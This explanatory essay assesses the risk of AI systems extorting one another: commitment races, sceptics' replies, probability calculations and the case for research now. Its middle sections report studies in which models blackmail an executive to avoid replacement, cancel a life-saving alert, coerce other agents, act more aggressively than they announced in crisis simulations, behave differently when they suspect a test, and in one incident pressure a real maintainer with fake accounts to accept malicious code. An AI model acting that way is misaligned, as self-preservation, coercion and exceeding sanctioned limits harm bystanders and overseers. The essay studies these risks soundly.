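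Finally, a bad commitment may outlast the AI that made it, because the AI could build its promises into a successor. People might also lock bad decisions about commitments into the first general AIs, as a researcher who studies commitment races warned in a discussion on LessWrong. One example was training an AI to follow a fair bargaining policy without adding other safeguards.

### What the sceptics can answer

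Sceptics can reply that early AIs will have less power to do harm. This is a good answer to fears of astronomical suffering, because an AI that depends on data centres run by humans couldn't simulate vast numbers of victims there for long without being noticed. It is a weaker answer to fears of an ordinary catastrophe, because existing weapons could kill a large part of humanity if a government gave an AI control of them.

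Humans will also still oversee these systems, and could cancel a reckless threat or shut down the AI that made it, if they notice in time and want to. But in a dispute between states, the overseers are on one side and may see an advantage in giving up control. Payne mentions experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

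The sceptics' third answer is that later systems can renegotiate. If two AIs inherit incompatible demands and nobody has acted on them yet, both gain by cancelling them, and they will have better tools for doing so than their predecessors. The claim that early AIs will be bad at making commitments is also in some tension with the claim that they will bind their successors. If their commitments are weak, the successors can drop them.

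However, an early AI might be able to bind itself to a commitment without being able to prove that it has. If Alice rigs her button but can't convince Bob that she has, he refuses and the button goes off, after which it is too late for later systems to renegotiate. Renegotiation therefore helps most with commitments that aren't triggered for a long time, and least with disputes that are decided while the AIs are still unskilled.

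### Where an AI's bargaining habits come from

A LessWrong commenter argued that a superintelligence won't need humans to teach it bargaining, because it would have a strong incentive to bargain well and would be much better at finding the best method than humans trying to work it out in advance. The commenter also asked why two AIs would start a war that both expected to last forever.

Another participant objected to treating superintelligences as ideal. They argued that a decade earlier, assuming perfect play was the only way to say anything definite about superintelligences. Now these systems will probably be successors of models like GPT-4, and people can study how such models are likely to learn bargaining. An AI might apply whatever rule its training instilled without reflecting on it. The participant expected superintelligences to be about as flawed as the NSA or the US Department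 of Defense, though in different ways. A superintelligence could start a war because it misjudged its opponent or made a mistake while preparing its weapons.

The two also disagreed about what humans should do. If AIs will work out good bargaining methods themselves, humans have little to contribute. The second participant wanted developers to make sure AIs reflect on how they bargain, and to train them to look for gains from trade instead of opportunities to exploit others. If developers couldn't rely on AIs to reflect, they could pick one method of dividing gains and train enough AIs to use it that others would adopt it as the obvious standard. The participant guessed that this might require training more than a third of AIs, or only those from the most prominent projects. Developers would have to do this before companies settled the training data for the AIs that eventually take over.

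Both could be right about different periods. An AI that has had time to reflect can replace a bad habit, and has good reason to, but it may not get that time before its first serious dispute. The researcher on commitment races added that an AI can be good at solving problems alone, or at cooperating when everyone wants the same outcome, without being good at handling commitments. Commitment problems are subtle and unlike most of what an AI will have met, so human specialists might understand them better than the first general AIs do. The researcher accepted that humans can safely leave some of this work to AIs. At a minimum, developers could tell an AI to be cautious about decisions involving commitments when it can't consult anyone, but humans would first have to know which decisions are dangerous.

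### Models that blackmailed an executive

Current models provide some evidence of what training produces. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents deliberately act against the people they work for. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the main test. Researchers made each model the email agent of a fictional company, and in some versions gave it a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The company's emails showed that an executive, Kyle, planned to replace the model and was having an affair.

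The leading models usually threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan to replace them. Nolan reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. None of the 16 models in the study attempted blackmail in control runs where nobody planned to replace them, so the threats were a response to the models' situation rather than random misbehaviour.

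In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved Kyle's life. On average, they did so about 60% of the time. This wasn't a threat, because his death would itself have prevented their replacement, but it suggests that the prospect of a fictional person's death did little to deter these models.

The blackmail test was artificial too. Anthropic's researchers limited the options so that a model had to choose between failing and doing harm. In some versions, emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib expects many models would have tried persuasion first without those emails. Models also blackmailed less often when they suspected a test.

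The situation also made extortion unusually attractive. A model about to be replaced has almost nothing left to lose, so a threat is worth making even if it will probably fail. AIs with a lot to lose might behave differently.

Later models have done much better on these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of the blackmail test and a corporate-espionage test in which none of 48 responses took the harmful action. But the sample is so small that models that misbehaved 6% of the time would still produce no harmful responses about one time in twenty. The scenarios are also well known, so newer models may have learned to recognise them. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

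*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also reports near-zero rates of blackmail, but higher rates of leaking confidential information. The researchers trained models on examples of harmless office-style tasks generated by other AIs. The models leaked information 15.5% of the time when trained on Gemini's examples and 11.0% when trained on Claude's, compared with a baseline of 4.6%. Gemini and Claude had received the same instructions and tasks. Developers can therefore unintentionally change how a model behaves in a conflict by training it on data that contains nothing obviously harmful. If early AIs help to train their successors, they could pass on bargaining habits in the same way, without any explicit commitment.

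### Models that threatened other models

Smith, Guo and colleagues believe their 2026 paper, *Inter-Agent Influence*, is the first study devoted to coercion between AI agents. They instructed one model to coerce another, so their results show how models act when told to coerce, not how often they would choose to make threats.

The models responded to these orders very differently. In tests where one model needed another's approval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. In 64% to 91% of their runs, they also raised the risk of harm to a named person in the scenario, who in effect became a hostage. The two Claude models rarely made threats in any of the tests. Opus 4.6 threatened its target 17 times in 2,221 runs, and Sonnet 4.6 four times in 2,240. These models belong to roughly the same generation, so it is hard to explain the difference by general ability.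 This supports the view that, for now, training determines whether an AI makes threats.

The threats achieved little in the approval tests. Instructing a model to coerce raised its approval rate by about six percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6 (18%) and more often than Gemini (13%) or Grok (12%). When targets refused after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it did not affect their decision. They did this even when refusing put the named person at risk. When targets approved, they never gave the threat as their reason, though Smith and colleagues note that a target might use the other side's arguments to give in without losing face.

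This looks like threat resistance, and sceptics can fairly cite it as support. But it didn't stop the threats, because the threateners were following instructions and had no stake in whether the threats worked. Refusal deters only agents that adapt to it. An early AI that threatens because it was trained or instructed to may not adapt, and then the hostages suffer no matter how principled the target is.

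A scheduling test came closer to ordinary bargaining. Two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for the people they represented. When the first assistant negotiated fairly, it got its favourite time in only 2.7% of runs. The researchers then told it to use one of three forms of pressure:

| Form of pressure | First assistant gets its favourite time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
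| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |

The researchers scored a favourite time as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5, and a costly one or no meeting as 0. The first assistant averaged at most about 0.54 when it used coercion, barely more than the 0.5 it would have got by always settling for an acceptable time. Its counterpart also did badly, since a failed negotiation left both without a meeting. Most failures occurred when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the first assistant turned down.

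Neither assistant had bound itself, and a deal that both preferred was available, yet the talks collapsed almost half the time. Runs with coercion had a limit of eight turns instead of the usual twelve, so some of those pairs might have agreed with more time. The first assistant also had instructions to push hard. Still, the result shows how a stubborn agent and one that won't simply give in can fail to reach a settlement, even without the subtler obstacles that theorists worry about.

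### Misreading a rival in a crisis

The simulated nuclear crises show a different weakness. In each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose what to do, which didn't have to match. Payne found that announcements and actions matched about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes. In the middle range of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see the pattern.

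Models also relied for too long on their opponents' past behaviour. GPT-5.2 often showed restraint early in games with a deadline, then escalated sharply near the end. In two of these games, Gemini cited its opponent's record of restraint just before being destroyed. In one, Gemini had noted that the apparent bluffing might conceal a real strike, but it still predicted something milder. Mistaken beliefs like these make early commitments dangerous.

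Accidents made the problem worse. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew that this was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament happened because accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale. Real AIs might have better ways to explain an accident to a rival, but the rival would still have to believe the explanation.

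### An AI that put pressure on a bystander

Those crises were fictional. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found that models had targeted real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs and involved 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

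In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This was coercion of a bystander, not extortion between AIs, because the maintainer had no part in the test and no rival AI stood to lose anything. The case is relevant because a capable model, without being told to, involved an outsider to reach its goal.

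The incident is also evidence about whether humans will keep early AIs in check. Human caution prevented the worst outcome, and AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI has since tightened its controls, so overseers learned from a failure that did little damage.

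Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) ran follow-up tests that replayed the situation in a simulation with no access to the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that doing so would harm real people.

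This gives us less reason to assume that a model that knows how to bargain well will do so. A model might explain correctly why it should never lock itself into a demand without knowing the other side's, and then make that mistake during a long and difficult task. Developers couldn't find out how their AI would respond to a threat just by asking it.

### Would stronger AIs behave the same way?

The AIs in these experiments couldn't make irrevocable commitments or inspect each other's code, and they had no resources of their own to lose. The results therefore don't show whether superintelligences with such abilities would avoid carrying out threats. They are more relevant to the first AIs that bargain over something important, which will probably be trained in similar ways.

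Sceptics can point out that blackmail was the usual response in Anthropic's 2025 test but almost never occurred in the 2026 reruns. Constantin reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) that Anthropic also found newer models began the Mythos 5 attack far less often in replays. If developers can correct bad habits this quickly, the first AIs with real power might already be fairly good bargainers.

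But in both cases the correction followed a failure that people could study. A confrontation between powerful AIs may be the first of its kind, with no earlier failure to learn from. Improvement is also becoming harder to measure. Järviniemi and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. So good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of how a stronger model would act in a real dispute.

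The risk depends largely on how long AIs will be able to do great harm before they become good at bargaining, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Faster progress would shorten this period, but it could also make each dispute more dangerous, because an AI has a reason to attack first if it expects its rival to overtake it soon.

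## How small must the risk be to count as negligible?

People who call extortion between AIs a negligible risk may mean that it is unlikely ever to harm humans. They may mean that the expected harm, which weights the harm of each outcome by its probability, is small. Or they may mean that working on the problem now would achieve little.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the other two. Suppose there is a 0.18% chance that an executed threat kills everyone alive, and a cheap precaution would halve that chance. Harm is improbable, but the expected death toll is about 14 million, and the precaution would halve it. Now suppose AIs often threaten to publish people's private messages and sometimes do it, and better security would stop them. Some harm is then almost certain, and it is preventable, but the expected harm is modest. A catastrophe could also be likely even though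 nothing people did today would affect it.

Governments already act on dangers far less probable than these. They spend large sums assessing asteroid impacts, for example, although experts put the annual probability of a large impact at about one in a billion (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*).

### Multiplying guesses

One way to estimate the probability is to multiply the chances of everything that has to happen. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works, and each assumes that everything above it has happened:

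- 0.3 that several rival AIs hold real power
- 0.2 that one of them makes a serious threat against another
- 0.1 that the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat
- 0.3 that the threat is to harm humans

The product is 0.0018, or 0.18%. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Factor | Lower value | Risk | Higher value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival powerful AIs (0.3) | 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.9 | 0.54% |
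| Serious threat (0.2) | 0.02 | 0.018% | 0.8 | 0.72% |
| Refusal and execution (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.018% | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Harm to humans (0.3) | 0.03 | 0.018% | 0.9 | 0.54% |

If a sceptic is right about any one factor, the risk could be close to zero, but a high risk depends on several factors being high. Even if every serious threat were refused and then carried out, the risk would be only 1.8%. Modest increases combine, though, and doubling all four factors raises the risk to 2.9%.

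The calculation also allows for only one threat. If rival AIs made ten serious threats, each with an independent 10% chance of ending badly, the chance of at least one ending badly would be 65%. If all ten involved the same hostages, the total risk would rise to about 1.2%.

A single figure hides how unsure people are about each factor. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose the chance of a serious threat is equally likely to be 0.39 or 0.01, and the chance of refusal and execution is equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01. Their averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, so if the two uncertainties are unrelated, the average risk is still 0.18%. But in three of the four combinations the risk is below 0.04%, and in the fourth it is about 0.67%. A sceptic could correctly say the risk is probably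 tiny, but the expected harm still depends on the average, and more than 90% of that average comes from the fourth combination.

### When one cause affects several factors

It is easy to get the 0.1 wrong, because it has to be the chance of refusal and execution in worlds where an AI has made a serious threat. Those worlds may be worse than average. Suppose that rival AIs bargain badly in 20% of the worlds where they exist:

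| | Share of worlds | Chance of a serious threat | Chance that a threat would end in refusal and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor bargainers | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Good bargainers | 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Average over all worlds | | 20% | 10% |

The averages match the original guesses, but poor bargainers make 60% of the threats. As a result, 25% of threats are refused and then carried out, rather than 10%, which raises the total risk from 0.18% to 0.45%.

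Splitting a factor into smaller conditions makes people more likely to treat related conditions as independent. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion works well only if three ratios are all favourable. A more destructive button for Alice improves two of them at once, since it makes giving in look better to Bob and does more harm for the same loss to Alice. So someone who gives each ratio a 60% chance of being favourable would be wrong to multiply those chances and conclude that all three will be favourable about 22% of the time.

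Dependence can also lower the risk. A target that cares deeply about people may nearly always give in to threats against them. If threats against humans were carried out only 3% of the time, and other threats about 13% of the time, the average would still be 10%, but the risk to humans would fall to about 0.05%. Nobody can tell whether the simple product is too high or too low without knowing which kind of dependence is stronger.

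### Doubts about the argument itself

A sceptic might object that the chance of refusal and execution is zero, because rational AIs never carry out threats. But an argument that something is impossible shows only that it is impossible if the argument is sound. As Ord and colleagues put it, the probability of a catastrophe X depends on whether the argument is sound (A) or not:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

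In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that AIs would never carry out threats, and accepts the 0.18% figure if that belief is wrong. The risk is then 0.018%. The sceptic would have to be more than 99.94% sure to get the risk below one in a million. The possibility of error can only raise an estimate that starts at zero, but it matters much less to someone whose estimate is already 10%.

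Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. The theorem about conditional commitments shows why this helps. Its proof is almost certainly correct, so we can say the calculations have a 99% chance of being right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that game theory describes advanced AIs well enough, and a 70% chance that the AIs could read each other's commitments and would have no secrets, as the model assumes. The argument as a whole is then 62% likely to be sound, and checking the proof again would barely raise that figure.

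Several arguments give more reassurance than one, provided that they don't fail together. Suppose the argument that AIs will settle and the argument that they will refuse threats are each 80% likely to be sound. If they are independent, there is only a 4% chance that both fail. But both depend on AIs bargaining skilfully. If there is a 10% chance that AIs don't, and both arguments fail in that case, the chance that both fail is at least 10%.

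### What people have estimated

Nobody appears to have published a probability that extortion between AIs will harm humans. The closest estimates cover broader categories. Redwood Research's 8% estimate for deliberate killing after an AI takeover includes killing for reasons unrelated to threats. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, says in *S-risks* that the likelihood of s-risks is unknown, but guesses that the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction". In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni also considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but gives no probability.

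Expert surveys offer little evidence about whether AIs will extort one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, reports a survey from May and June 2026 whose topics included losses from cybercrime and the chance that large economies become more authoritarian.

"Much lower than extinction" also covers a wide range of probabilities. If the risk of extinction were 5%, a risk twenty times smaller would be 0.25%, which is higher than the 0.18% in the example. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. An obvious objection is Pascal's mugging, since anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. The paper's reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply is harder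 to make for extortion, because no one has published probabilities for it.

The paper also argues that rough estimates are unavoidable. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Since doing nothing is also a choice, people have to decide using whatever estimates they have.

### What executed threats could cost a good future

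William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay from August 2025, that threats could decide whether the future is good or bad even if they are rarely carried out. They think only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best possible one, and they doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. Their main hope is that a minority who do will trade with everyone else. For example, if most people wanted an ordinary utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligence could help by making contracts that nobody can break.

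But binding commitments would also let groups threaten one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about threats to cause harm than about threats to destroy or withhold something good, because threatening harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

They then suppose that executed threats use 1% of all resources and do as much harm as possible. Count the best possible future as 100. If a unit of resources spent on harm matters as much as a unit spent on good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98, so threats cost it 2 points. If harm weighs 99 times as much, the 1% cancels everything the other 99% achieves. At 100 times, the future is worse than nothing. In general, if harm weighs w times as much as good, spending a share of 1/(1 + w) on harm is enough to cancel the rest:

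| Weight of harm compared with good | Share of resources that cancels all the good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

These figures assume that everyone else uses their resources perfectly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that, setting s-risks aside, the expected value of the future if humanity survives is about 5–10% of the best possible. If the remaining resources did only a tenth of the good they could, and harm weighed 99 times as much as good, using about 0.1% of all resources for harm would cancel out all the good.

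Harm could have such a high weight because preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or because extreme suffering takes fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for it. Harm could also outweigh good if there is a limit to how good a future can be. Suppose a future contains 10,000 units of good and 1,000 of harm, and no future can be worth more than 100. If the harm is subtracted before the limit is applied, the total is 9,000, which the limit reduces to 100. But if the limit applies only to the good, the total is 100 − 1,000 = −900, and no additional good can raise it.

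Threats that succeed would also do damage, even though they are not carried out. If the minority with the right values starts with 10% of all resources and hands over half under threat, it can then do only half as much good. Laws may not prevent this. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that existing laws forbid many kinds of blackmail but still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that it may be hard to define objectively which threats to forbid.

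### How strong is this argument?

Ethical views differ on how much weight to give harm. DiGiovanni describes views on which preventing intense suffering always comes first, but notes that on classical utilitarianism and some other views, creating very good lives can matter more than reducing an improbable risk of suffering. On a view that weighs the two equally, losing 2 points out of 100 is serious, but much less serious than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know which view is right. They recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to them.

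The share of resources may also be far below 1%, which is an illustrative figure. Suppose there is a 0.18% chance that executed threats use 1% of all resources, and otherwise they use none. The expected share is then 0.0018%, and harm would have to weigh more than 55,000 times as much as good to cancel the expected good from the remaining resources. But the 0.18% figure is for harm to humans, and threateners might also harm animals or digital minds.

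Threateners also have reason to choose harms that take few resources to inflict, which keeps the share of resources spent on carrying out threats small. But the better they get at this, the more harm each unit of resources does, so even a small share can do a lot of harm. The argument gives good reason to take executed threats seriously even if they are rare, but it can't show that they will happen.

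### Would work now help?

The objection that humans have little reason to study bargaining, because advanced AIs will work it out themselves, mostly repeats the claim that the risk is improbable. If the 0.18% already allows for everything AIs will work out themselves, it covers only the cases where they fail. To show that studying bargaining is useless, a sceptic also has to argue that humans couldn't prevent those failures.

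Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that humans may be able to reduce the risk. Two AIs that favour different bargaining rules first have to agree on a rule, and each rule favours one of them. Bargaining over which rule to use would also require a rule, so there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". Torges accepts that reasonable AIs might escape this by discussing which rule is best, but doesn't think training is guaranteed to produce such AIs.

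Today's developers may find it easier to agree because they know less. In the earlier example of two AIs dividing 100 units of hardware, one standard rule gives each of them 50, while the other gives A about 67 and B about 33. Once the AIs know which of them is A, they have a reason to disagree about the rule. A developer that thinks its AI is equally likely to be A or B expects 50 under either rule, so it cares only that both sides use the same one. Torges adds that most people are more eager to avoid a disaster than to win a slightly larger share, which should also make agreement easier.

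Developers could act on this by training their AIs in compatible ways or by building a single AI together. Torges doesn't expect them to do so by default, especially in a close race, where each may settle on a design before seeing what the others have chosen. Their AIs might also end up compatible without any planning, for instance if a third party sold a bargaining module that everyone used because it worked well, which would reduce the need for deliberate work.

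The evidence that separate training causes trouble is weak. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game. Average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48% of the sum, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies of people from different cultures playing together find less cooperation than within one culture, but distrust of strangers could explain this as well as different ideas of fairness could.

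Another doubt is whether anyone can predict the effects of such work. DiGiovanni accepts that later events could cancel or reverse small improvements made now. The most promising targets are choices that will soon become hard to undo, because people need to predict only a short way ahead. How early AIs are trained may be one of those choices, if those AIs will bargain badly and could bind their successors. DiGiovanni adds that extra effort may achieve a lot because few people work on s-risks. 80,000 Hours puts the number at fewer than 50 worldwide, but it also knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas, so it recommends the work only sometimes.

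### Why so little is public

MacAskill and Moorhouse point to only two existing discussions of threats, Clifton's research agenda and Baumann's proposal for surrogate goals, and say they haven't looked into the subject much themselves. They think there are so few partly because researchers fear encouraging threats. An essay explaining which hostages a target cares about most could help a threatener as easily as a defender.

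This makes the risk harder to judge from outside. Researchers may have unpublished reasons for concern, or they may have found that the danger is smaller than it looks and not said so. The lack of published estimates is therefore poor evidence for either side. Arguments also get less outside criticism, so a flaw in them is more likely to have gone unnoticed.

The case for secrecy depends partly on who might learn from what is published. A superintelligence that can work out bargaining for itself can presumably work out threats too, so publishing would teach it little. Publication matters more if the readers are people, or early AIs that pick up habits from their training data. But if human writing can teach those AIs to make threats, it may also teach them to bargain safely, which is a reason to think some work now could help.
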